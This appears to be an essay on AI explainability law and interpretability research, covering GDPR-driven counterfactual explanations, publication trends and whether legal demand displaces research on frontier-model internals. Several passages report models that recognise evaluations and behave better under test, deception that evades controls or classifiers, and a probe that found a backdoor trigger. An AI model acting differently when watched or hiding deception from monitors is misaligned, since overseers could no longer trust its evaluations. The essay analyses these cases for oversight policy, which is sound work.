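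Industry leaders have recently proposed conditions for releasing or further developing models, but these don't require examining model internals. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei explained that Anthropic had first favoured transparency because a law written before the risks were clear might impose pointless requirements and miss the main dangers. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency* reports that he now supports mandatory third-party testing of models above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block a model that failed. Testers could examine all four areas through behaviour alone, although a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested would cause the most difficulty in tests for loss of control.

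OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes that developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh for a first proposal, but no model can fail the check until OpenAI sets a standard of evidence.

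### What American law requires

California's SB 53, a disclosure law in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents, which can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. A developer may support its risk assessment with evidence from a model's activations, but the law doesn't require such evidence. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk.

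New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes much the same approach, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It does not require evidence about model internals either.

US federal law does not require developers to provide evidence about a model's internals. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers take part in a government evaluation programme before deploying advanced AI. Officials could demand the model's code, training data and weights. They could use the weights to study the model's internals, but the developer would not have to file an interpretability study. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (June 2026) described Anthropic's ideas for regulation as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. A compulsory check on model internals would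 go further than Anthropic's ideas.

### What developers publish voluntarily

Developers already include some evidence about internals in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported suppressing internal representations associated with recognising artificial or suspicious situations, and the model misbehaved more often when some of these were suppressed. Advocates of internal checks have this kind of evidence in mind because it suggests that the model's awareness of such situations was improving its behaviour in tests.

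For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an AI investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of the model's behavioural tests. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for several internal states. A score of at least 6 meant that the readings connected the state to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures use a stricter criterion than AISI's 96%, which also includes runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test and then ignored the possibility.

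The post mainly criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the behaviour of Mythos 5.2. Readers learn that awareness affected choices in many transcripts, but not whether the model would otherwise have behaved slightly or much worse. The wording also leaves it unclear how common awareness was overall. A disclosure rule could require the company to provide the missing estimate or state that it had not made one.

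According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI and Google have also reported that their recent models are harder to monitor. These reports concern the models' reasoning text more than their activations. All of this is voluntary, so each company chooses its own measures and can drop one when the results become embarrassing.

### Objections and replies

Many interpretability researchers accept that their methods are immature. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the field has produced few tools that make the most advanced systems safer in practice. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* adds that the field lacks clear signals of success, such as the benchmark scores that other machine-learning researchers use. Competent analysts can also extract contradictory circuits from the same small model. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that interpretability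 falls well short of the guarantees regulators would need. They would rather require human approval for high-risk decisions that use deep learning.

This is a strong objection to making approval depend on an internal check. An authority might block a safe model because of a faulty measurement, and the developer would have good grounds to challenge the decision in court. The objection is much weaker against requiring disclosure or access, which doesn't require anyone to treat a method as reliable. Sharkey and colleagues also argue that internal methods need not outperform the alternatives to be worth using alongside them. Models' growing awareness of being tested strengthens that reply because it makes the alternatives worse.

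A second worry is false assurance. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the deceptions that researchers have planted in test models. If it finds nothing in a new model, a regulator may relax, although nobody knows how well it catches deceptions that arise in other ways. Training the model against the classifier could also hide deception, as penalizing a model's written reasoning can. Regulators could reduce both risks by requiring developers to report their methods' known failures and by letting auditors use checks that the developer did not use in training. Neither remedy would reveal a kind of deception that no available method can detect.

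Requirements can also become a formality. A developer could file the same activation charts with every release, and an official without the expertise to question them might only confirm that they had arrived. This is close to the low-value compliance that Amodei feared when he first favoured transparency. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposes starting with flexible, lightweight standards that can change as best practice develops. Such standards make useless requirements easier to drop, but could also let a developer do very little. A safety case is harder to turn into a formality, provided that reviewers can reject it.

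Companies can also use reports of progress to argue against regulation. In a 2023 submission to a House of Lords committee, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, acknowledged that safety advocates often pointed to the "black box" nature of AI models but claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Sharkey and colleagues call this claim false, since progress had been real but modest. They also warn that companies, which do much of the field's research, publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest.

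Compulsory filings might give lobbyists more material of this kind, especially if developers reported only their successes. A rule could instead require developers to state how much of a model's behaviour they had tried and failed to explain. If such filings had existed in 2023, the committee could have compared the firm's claim with the developers' own reports.

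## How legal demand shaped research on explainable AI

The GDPR's duty to explain has applied since 2018, while rules that would require evidence about model internals are still proposals, so the GDPR's effect on research should be easier to find. Many researchers cite it in their introductions, but this is weak evidence of its influence, because they may have chosen the topic first and added the citation to make the work look useful. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), for instance, attributes a rise in research on explainable robots partly to the GDPR's "right to explanation" without testing the claim. Better evidence would be a method that researchers designed around a legal problem, or a change in the amount or type of research that other causes can't explain.

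### Counterfactual explanations

The clearest case is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender telling an applicant who earns £30,000 that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to explanation, and that any attempt to create one would run into the complexity of the models and companies' wish to protect trade secrets. It therefore focused on what an affected person needs an explanation for, and listed three purposes: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to get a better result next time. None of these requires an account of the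 model's internal logic. The paper proposed that companies offer counterfactuals, which state what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Companies would do this for all automated decisions, including approvals, whether or not the law requires it.

To find a counterfactual, software looks for the changed application x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f gives the model's score, and y′ is the score the applicant needed. The first term penalises missing that score, and the second penalises large changes. The software raises λ, the weight on the first term, until x′ comes close enough to the target. Wachter and her co-authors suggest measuring the size of a change as

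d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between people's values for input k and the median. If it is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debts, earning £15,000 more counts as 1.5 and owing £6,000 less counts as 3. If either change would win approval, the software reports the income. This measure tends to change a few inputs and leave the rest alone, which keeps the explanation short.

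The title is slightly misleading, because the team searched for x′ with a standard optimiser that uses the model's gradients. But the applicant doesn't see those gradients, and a lender that can only query a model could search for x′ by trial and error.

The team tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. With a poorly chosen distance measure, the software suggested impossible values, such as an earlier grade average of −1.6. It also always changed Black students' race to white, which exposed the network's bias. But a counterfactual that mentions only income does not show that race had no effect, because it describes just one of the ways to change the result.

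Most of the mathematics behind counterfactual explanations already existed when the GDPR debate gave the technique a new purpose and a new audience. Researchers had been computing tiny changes to images that make a network misclassify them, which Wachter and colleagues call "a counterfactual by a different name". David Martens and Foster Provost had also looked for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page as adult content.

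A large literature on counterfactuals followed. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Chou, Moreira and colleagues found that most papers on counterfactuals in explainable AI dated from 2019 or later. Researchers tried other distance measures and looked for changes that a person could realistically make. Some papers kept the legal purpose in view. *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2021), for example, cites counterfactuals as a reasonable way to explain decisions lawfully. But the keywords in the papers Chou and colleagues collected relate more to medicine, with terms such as "patient treatment" and "diagnosis", so the GDPR was probably not the only reason for the interest.

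Chou and colleagues object that the main algorithms are not based on a theory of causation and can mistake correlations for causes. This matters when a lender advises an applicant on what to change. For example, if she changes jobs to earn £45,000, she will have spent less time with her employer, which may lower her score. The objection matters less when she only wants to know how the model treated her application, since the lender can check that by rerunning the model.

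Wachter and her co-authors proposed counterfactual explanations because they thought the GDPR required too little. But since the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, companies may be able to use these explanations to comply with the GDPR.

### Growth in publications

The timing of growth in explainable AI papers is consistent with a legal explanation. Jacovi (2023) assembled 5,199 papers for *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* from keyword searches, existing reading lists and citations. Outside computer science, growth was strongest in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and began to apply it in 2018, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021.

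Other reviews also found a change around 2018. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022) screened 1,707 articles, kept 58 empirical studies, and found that their number increased from 2018 onward. Chou and colleagues found that the keywords in their collection shifted towards interpretability around 2016 and towards explainable AI around 2018. They connected both shifts to the GDPR, but their only evidence was the timing.

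Military demand could explain the same timing equally well. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, formulated a programme called Explainable AI in 2015, invited proposals in 2016 and started work in May 2017. According to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, it funded 11 teams to develop explainable systems and another to study the psychology of explanation. DARPA wanted intelligence analysts to know when to believe a system's recommendations, and operators to know when to rely on autonomous vehicles. Some of the money went to research on model internals. One team, for example, probed networks to find how they represented concepts that people use. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the term "XAI" to 2004 but cites an earlier review that credits DARPA's paper with making it popular.

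| Year of fast growth | EU law | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The EU adopts the GDPR | DARPA invites proposals; Ribeiro and colleagues publish LIME |
| 2018 | The GDPR starts to apply | DARPA's teams begin formal evaluations |
| 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | DARPA's four-year programme ends |

Deep learning was spreading throughout this period, which gave researchers more opaque models to explain, and they would have had reason to study them without any new law. The EU also funded some of the research directly. For example, a European Research Council project called XAI funded State and colleagues, who asked legal experts to judge explanation tools. Grants like this can increase the number of papers even if no company feels legal pressure to explain anything.

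Jacovi's collection favours computer science, influential papers and papers that use recognised keywords, so some of the apparent growth could come from researchers adopting a common vocabulary. The collection also offers weak evidence that few computer scientists read much law. A single article, "Accountable Algorithms", received 44.4% of the citations from computer science explainability papers to law papers. The percentages Jacovi lists are consistent with a total of only 54 such citations. The true number is higher, because the database classified at least one relevant article, Goodman and Flaxman's on the right to explanation, as mathematics.

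### What a causal test would need

To separate the GDPR's effect from other influences, a researcher would have to estimate how many explainability papers would have appeared without the law. They could adapt the method in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026), which compares the number of mathematics papers posted online in 2026 with a forecast based on a weighted mix of other fields.

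For explainability, the mix could consist of machine-learning topics that grew with deep learning but had little to do with the GDPR, such as speech recognition. Suppose the mix predicted 350 explainability papers in 2019 and researchers published 400. The GDPR could then account for some of the extra 50, but so could DARPA.

Comparing European researchers with American ones would not isolate the GDPR's effect on research. DARPA funding raised American output in the same years, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. The GDPR also applies to American companies with European customers, and researchers everywhere read the same papers. A better design might compare companies or research groups within one country that handle different amounts of European personal data.

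Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, used a design of this kind to study AI patents from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. After the GDPR, applicants with more exposure to EU markets filed more patents for methods that need little data and fewer for methods that need a lot. Firms based in the EU accounted for most of the effect. This is good evidence that a privacy law can redirect technical work, but patents on data-saving methods are not evidence of how the law affected work on explanation.

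The finding is also uncertain. A student thesis, *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025), compared patents from Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with patents from Canada and Israel and found no significant shift. Martin and von Grafenstein reviewed the economic literature and concluded that researchers had studied the GDPR's effect on innovation surprisingly little and that some well-known papers had significant flaws.

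Nobody appears to have run such a test on explainability research. The GDPR very probably influenced the work on counterfactuals, where researchers stated their legal reasons, but how much it contributed to the field's overall growth is unknown.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

The GDPR requires explanations that people can understand, so research that served this purpose would test explanations on people. The latest large count suggests that such tests are rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases such as "user interview" or "human feedback". The team removed 16 that were off topic, read the rest, and found that 128 had tested an explanation on people, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

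This is probably an undercount, because the search would miss a user study that appears only in the body of a paper. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at 12 leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. About one in five included a test with users, nearly thirty times the rate in the larger count. The two samples differ, but such a wide gap suggests that the keyword search missed many studies. Even in the smaller sample, most papers had no user test, and one in three offered only examples that looked convincing.

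The tests that researchers do run are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some used only two or three experts. Many researchers recruited students in place of doctors or pilots. Suh and colleagues also found that many researchers simply asked participants whether an output was explainable. A refused applicant could answer yes and still be unable to spot a mistake in her data.

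User tests can't establish everything the law requires. Nauta and colleagues warn that people may prefer a simple explanation that fits their expectations over one that is more faithful to the model. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, a lender must explain the procedure it "actually applied", and a survey of applicants can't show whether the explanation describes that procedure. Researchers would have to test the explanation against the model to see whether it is faithful, and survey people to see whether they understand it.

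DARPA required its teams to run experiments measuring users' satisfaction, how well they understood the system and did their tasks, and whether they trusted it appropriately. The agency could insist on this because it paid for the work. The GDPR binds the companies that make decisions, so a researcher can publish a new method without showing that it would help anyone use their rights.

### The gap between policy and research

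Policymakers have given researchers few clear goals. Nannini and colleagues collected official communications, reports, laws and standards from 2018 onward in the EU, the US and the UK, identified common themes, and compared them with research on explanation. They found that policies treat explanations mainly as a tool for managing risk. The European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI set out a broad strategy but barely mentioned explainability.

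The GDPR does not specify what type of explanation is enough. Nannini and his co-authors argue that without a common legal baseline, companies find research results difficult to adopt. A researcher can show that a new method is faster or more stable than SHAP, but not that a court would accept its output. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling, which came after their study, gives researchers a clearer target.

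Researchers are partly responsible for the gap. Nannini and his co-authors cite studies in which people misread explanations or accepted them uncritically, a problem that better legal definitions would not remove. They also call for more work on what different audiences need.

### When compulsory explanations could hurt consumers

Economists have asked whether a duty to explain would help consumers even if the explanations were good and cost nothing. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, modelled two competing firms, such as lenders. Each customer chooses the firm that offers the higher value of

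V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

V is what any loan is worth to the customer, q is the quality of the firm's product, θ is how much this customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the customer's loss from an unsatisfactory explanation. The distance |x − e| measures how poorly the firm's way of explaining suits the customer, and t is how much a poor fit matters. The regulator sets ξ, the level of explanation, from 0 for none to 1 for full.

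The model assumes that every customer buys from one of the firms, that quality is costly, and that explaining a decision does not reduce quality. In the most relevant case, the firms use different methods of explanation and customers choose mainly by which method suits them. Each firm can then charge more, because its customers would lose something by switching. Fuller explanations suit all customers better, which shrinks the difference between the firms and forces them to compete on price.

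Suppose t is 100, each firm gets half the customers, and each spends 1 on quality per customer in the market. Competition then brings the price down to 100 × (1 − ξ):

| Level of explanation | Price | Each firm's revenue per customer in the market | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 49 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 24 |
| 98% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Full | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If the regulator requires full explanation, both firms lose money and leave, so the customers the mandate is supposed to help have nobody to borrow from. As long as the requirement doesn't drive the firms out, customers gain from lower prices as well as better explanations. In this example, a regulator could require 98% of a full explanation without driving either firm out, which is much less alarming than the paper's title suggests. Mohammadi and colleagues also find that a well-chosen mandate never leaves society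 as a whole worse off than a rule that lets firms opt out, although in some markets it is no better.

The model also leaves out applicants who are refused a loan and use an explanation to contest the decision, the people the GDPR is mainly meant to protect. Every customer in the model gets a product. Real lenders would also differ even if they fully explained their decisions, for example in their branches and the types of loan they offer. The result is a reason to study how a mandate affects competition, but a weak argument against telling applicants why they were refused.

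*Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) presents a second model, in which a firm can pay to make its algorithm easier to understand. This makes it cheaper for the firm to find and fix violations before an auditor arrives. If greater explainability does not affect the auditor's chance of success, the threat of audits always leads the firm to invest in it.

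But clearer algorithms may be easier to audit. Suppose a firm has a 20% chance of breaking the rules, faces an audit half the time and would pay a fine of €10 million. If the auditor catches 30% of violations in an opaque algorithm, the expected fine is €300,000. If the auditor catches 90% in a clear one, it is €900,000. Unless the clear algorithm saves the firm more than €600,000 in other ways, the firm is better off with the opaque one, and may even pay to make its algorithm harder to understand. In such cases, Lambin and Raizonville suggest that regulators consider a minimum standard of explainability or no audits at all.

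## Whether legal demand takes effort away from understanding frontier models

The GDPR very probably steered some researchers toward counterfactual explanations. This would have taken effort away from the study of frontier models only if those researchers, or their funding, would otherwise have gone into it.

### The displacement argument

The argument that legal demand causes displacement has four premises:

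1. The law mostly requires explanations of single decisions for people outside the company.
2. This requirement draws people, money and prestige into producing such explanations.
3. Without it, they would have gone into research on the internals of frontier models.
4. The methods and findings that result are of no use in that research.

The size of the loss depends on all four. Suppose legal demand brings 100 researchers into work on customer explanations. If 95 of them would otherwise have worked on speech recognition or left academia, frontier research has lost five people. If the 100 invent something that safety researchers can use, the loss is even smaller.

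*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* supports part of the argument by predicting that companies will put substantial resources into explainable models to limit their legal risk, "even if such models do not actually improve accuracy or safety". It also claims that upcoming laws have led companies to market half-finished explanation products. The paper does not establish that the money spent on compliance would otherwise have paid for research on frontier models.

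Some contributors to AI safety forums argue that most explainability research aims to increase users' trust, often without measuring whether the trust is warranted. They think this research reveals almost nothing about how a network computes, and so has no bearing on catastrophic risk. One contributor guessed that this was true of more than 90% of the field, but did not count.

### Explanations from outside the model

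Laws that protect applicants, such as the GDPR's right of access, Article 86 of the AI Act and US lending law, generally concern single decisions. But bank supervisors ask how a model behaves across a whole loan book, and the AI Act's technical documentation covers the entire system. Even the GDPR requires a general description in advance as well as an explanation of the decision afterwards.

A company can usually comply with these rules without studying its model's internals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that lawmakers framed the European rules largely around systems and decisions rather than an agent's internal reasoning. So the premise is well supported if it means that the law mostly accepts explanations from outside the model. The main exception is the AI Act's Article 55, which gives developers of the most capable models some reason to look inside them.

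The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive might have demanded more. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a fault in an AI system caused a claimant's loss. *False Sense of Security* expected that companies would respond to this presumption with far more detail than a refused applicant needs, probably including datasets and methods. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

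A court ruling on what "general logic" means in the AI Act's documentation rules would do most to settle how far legal demand takes effort away from understanding frontier models. Under a strict reading, providers would have to investigate what their networks had learned.

### Compliance work and research

Legal demand helped SHAP and similar tools spread through banks, but it is harder to find its effect on research. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Respondents could name several goals:

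| Goal of the explanations | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Understanding patterns in data | 58.8% |
| Increasing trust | 58.8% |
| Debugging models | 52.9% |
| Complying with regulations | 8.8% |

The last figure represents three people. The sample is small and may include few compliance staff, and some respondents who wanted to increase trust may have been thinking of auditors. Even so, the answers don't suggest that the field works mainly for regulators.

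The same team used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model labelled 31% as concept-based, meaning that they explain a model in terms of concepts people recognise. This group includes work on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features. It labelled 19% as mechanistic interpretability and 18% as feature attribution, with some overlap between the groups. The team checked 25 of the labels by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

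Research on model internals was therefore at least as prominent at these conferences as the methods banks use for refusal letters. The count leaves out law journals and conferences on human-computer interaction, where explanations for outsiders probably receive more attention.

In practice, however, 70.6% of the survey's respondents had used feature attribution. Legal demand may therefore influence which tools companies install more than which questions these researchers study. Another possible explanation is that attribution tools are easy to obtain.

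Prestige seems to have drawn researchers toward studying model internals. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how academics who already studied language models increasingly adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability" because it attracted students, grants and attention. This supports the idea that researchers follow incentives, but these incentives favoured the same work that legal demand is supposed to have reduced.

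There is reasonably good evidence that legal demand redirects resources in companies' compliance work, but poor evidence that it does so in research. Company budgets that separate compliance from research would provide better evidence, as would employment records showing who moved between them after a new law took effect.

### Where mechanistic interpretability came from

The study of circuits did not begin as compliance work. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, the heatmaps that mark which pixels influenced an image classifier. Researchers were becoming sceptical of those maps at the time. Amodei also traces the field to Olah, drawing on what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

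Many of the people who joined later came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning. Arguments that language models could threaten humanity's survival often attracted them. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, gave millions of dollars in research grants. The affiliations of Sharkey and colleagues, who surveyed the field's open problems in 2025, reflect these origins. They include AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, safety organisations such as Apollo Research and METR, and universities. Few people recruited this way are likely to have been choosing between studying frontier models and working on refusal letters.

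This history is weaker evidence about everyone else. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a division between the newcomers and the academics who had been analysing the internals of language models since about 2016 and had their own workshop from 2018. Neither group mainly produces explanations for customers. The history shows that mechanistic interpretability had its own supply of people and money, but it doesn't show what researchers who took up counterfactual explanations in 2018 would have done without the GDPR, and some of them had the skills to study frontier models.

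The field also grew quickly while European lawmakers were writing and passing the AI Act. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, says it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. AI research as a whole was growing too. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) found that the number of papers accepted at five major AI conferences rose from 14,399 in 2024 to 19,800 in 2025.

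The growth in research on internals is evidence against the idea that the number of researchers is fixed, so that each person working on customer explanations is one fewer for everything else. Legal demand for explanations could still have displaced some research on internals, which might have grown even faster without it.

Demand for explainability may even have increased the total effort spent on interpretability. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a paper largely about understanding what goes on inside models, is a small example of how this could happen. Its acknowledgements list funding from Coefficient Giving, which supports AI safety research, and from a US government health-research programme on "Safe and Explainable AI". That programme isn't a legal duty, but it shows that money given in the name of explainability can reach people who study models' internals.

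There is very little evidence that researchers who work on explanations for customers would otherwise have studied the internals of frontier models. A fairly easy test would be to follow researchers after their explainability grants ended. If most of them moved to studying the internals of large models, the grants had probably kept them from that work. If most moved to medical imaging or left research, the grants had taken little effort away from frontier research.

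### What AI companies choose to study

Companies keep the weights of most frontier models private, so a few research managers at those companies may matter more to this question than hundreds of academics. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* collected papers on safe AI development published between January 2022 and July 2024 that appeared on the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI or had a first author from one of these companies. It then put each paper in one of 11 categories.

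The first version of the study found 61 papers, of which 17 (28%) were on mechanistic interpretability. Only improving the use of human feedback in training had a larger share (34%). A corrected version has 80 papers, including 19 on mechanistic interpretability (24%). Its text still attributes 12 of 17 to Anthropic, so Anthropic's share of the 19 is unclear.

All three companies operated under much the same laws, so the law is unlikely to explain such an uneven distribution. The study suggests that Anthropic's values and history may explain it. It also mentions commercial motives that would apply to any of the companies. Impressive interpretability work helps a company hire technical staff, even if customers hardly notice it, and understanding its models better may help a company improve them.

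These counts can't show how the companies divided their effort between studying model internals and producing explanations for customers, because the study searched only for safety research. They also exclude unpublished work and end before the AI Act took effect.

The study suggests that law might also hold back research on internals without moving anyone into compliance work, because a company may worry that progress in interpretability would invite regulation that depends on it. For example, a government might want to forbid driverless cars from considering pedestrians' demographic details when planning for a crash. Such a rule is difficult to enforce as long as nobody can check this inside the network. A carmaker that learned how to check would remove that obstacle to regulating itself and its competitors.

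The same prospect could encourage research instead. A company that expects the rule anyway gains an advantage by understanding its models before its rivals do. The study bases both possibilities on reasoning about incentives and offers no evidence that either has changed a company's plans. It also assumes that explainability rules would probably require significant advances in interpretability, but companies can satisfy most current rules by varying inputs and recording outputs. Both effects are therefore probably small today, and would grow if lawmakers began to require evidence about models' internals. Companies' internal research plans from before and after such a proposal would show which effect was stronger, but companies have little reason to release them.

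### Methods that crossed over

Olah wanted to set the study of circuits apart from saliency maps, yet Saphra and Wiegreffe report that gradient-based feature attribution, the technique behind many of those maps, has since become a tool for studying circuits. It speeds up activation patching, which swaps activations between an original and an altered sentence one component at a time. Gradients give an approximate answer for all the components at once:

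estimated effect ≈ (a₁ − a₀) × g

Here a₁ is a component's activation on the original sentence, a₀ is its activation on the altered one, and g is how much the model's answer changes per unit of that activation. If a₁ is 1.0, a₀ is 0.2 and g is 0.5, the estimated effect is (1.0 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.40. The researcher needs only one run on each sentence and one backward calculation, which produces g for every component. The estimate assumes the answer changes at a constant rate between the two activations. This assumption can be wrong, so a careful researcher uses the estimates to pick promising components and then actually patches them.

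Simple classifiers trained on activations, known as probes, also moved from academic research into safety work. Barez and colleagues describe how academics popularised them to test whether networks had learned grammatical categories and other linguistic structure. Safety researchers later used one to detect the hidden trigger in the insecure-code experiment.

Frontier research lost some effort for a reason unrelated to legal demand: academic and safety researchers did not read each other's work. Academics had found that without proper controls, a probe could appear to extract more information from random values than from a trained network. Such warnings could have reached safety researchers sooner. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote several academics who complained that newcomers from the safety community were rediscovering old methods and repeating old debates.

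These examples show that some explanation research is useful for studying internals, but not that the research prompted by law is. Researchers were already making gradient-based saliency maps in 2014 and using probes in 2016, before the GDPR applied, and neither technique was developed to meet a legal duty. The counterfactual explanation, the method with the clearest legal origin, shows an applicant what would have changed the result but not how the model reached it. A safety researcher could use SHAP or a counterfactual to choose which inputs to investigate, but would then need other tools to study the model's internals.

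Someone could test the premise properly by taking 200 recent papers on the internals of language models, tracing each method to the work that introduced it, and recording how often legal demands were a stated reason for that work. Until then, the claim that results do not transfer remains plausible for legally driven work and wrong for the wider field.

### Other reasons for the turn to practical goals

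Some interpretability researchers have recently given up on fully understanding models in favour of more practical goals, and they give reasons other than the influence of customers and regulators. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over a year. The team now wants to work directly on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence go well and where it has an advantage over other researchers. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which are experiments on current models that stand in for future problems.

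Disappointing results also contributed to this change of direction, which can be explained without the GDPR. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on a model that recognised when it was being tested, where a simple adjustment to the activations worked better than more complex methods. According to Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is "probably dead" because of technical and practical barriers.

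*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* gives other causes of the pressure to be practical. Ordinary prompting or further training often steers a language model better than interpretability methods do. Most of those methods need access to weights, so outsiders cannot apply them to closed frontier models. Conferences accept papers on new methods without asking whether anyone can use the methods. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, reviewers flagged more than a fifth of the submissions as not actionable enough. The paper treats policy as one of several areas where interpretability could be useful, alongside others such as fixing faulty models and helping doctors judge a diagnosis.

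Critics of the practical turn think something is crowding out understanding. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying internals, then have to compete with methods that skip it, so the work that survives is whatever scores well, even if it explains little. On this account, the competition comes from performance measures that researchers themselves chose, and repealing every legal duty to explain a decision would not change it.

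Barez and colleagues report that supporters of the ambitious programme argue that only a complete account of a model can rule out a hidden dangerous mechanism. But training one kind of analysis tool on a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and frontier models are far larger. Barez and colleagues also warn that heavy investment in mechanistic interpretability could delay other protections, such as safety training and safeguards that monitor behaviour. Even proof that legal demand had drawn ten researchers away from this work would therefore not prove that models had become less safe, because those researchers might have achieved more elsewhere.

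### When a weak explanation satisfies the regulator

Weak explanations could also do harm without taking scientists away from frontier research. Suppose a bank sends refused applicants letters based on SHAP, and its regulator accepts them. The bank then has little reason to pay for a better method, and suppliers have little reason to develop one. Lawmakers may conclude that they have dealt with the problem of opaque AI. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* warns that companies could meet a legal threshold in place of a scientific one.

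The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues shows why a better method might struggle to win customers. It found that 44.1% of respondents did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. More than half had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only 29.4% because rigorous research supported it. Nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. If the people who run these tools can't tell a faithful explanation from a convincing one, an official who sees only the finished letter is even less likely to be able to.

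There is less evidence about what regulators accept, and some of it counts against the worry. In the *Dun & Bradstreet* case, Austria's data-protection authority and the Court of Justice both required a fuller explanation than the credit agency wanted to give. Nobody has yet enforced the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, so it is too early to say how demanding the authorities enforcing them will be.

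The effect on frontier models would also be indirect. An official who accepts a refusal letter has no say over whether a frontier model is safe to release, and the AI Office could not treat the letter as evidence about sabotage. False reassurance would more likely spread through politics, as happened when a venture capital firm told a parliamentary committee that the "black box" problem had been solved.

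Evidence from inside a model can also falsely reassure people. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that analyses 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit, when the circuit is in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers state exactly what they examined. Even careful work can be incomplete. One team described the algorithm that small networks had learned for a problem in abstract algebra, a second argued that this description was incomplete, and a third showed that both accounts had left something out.

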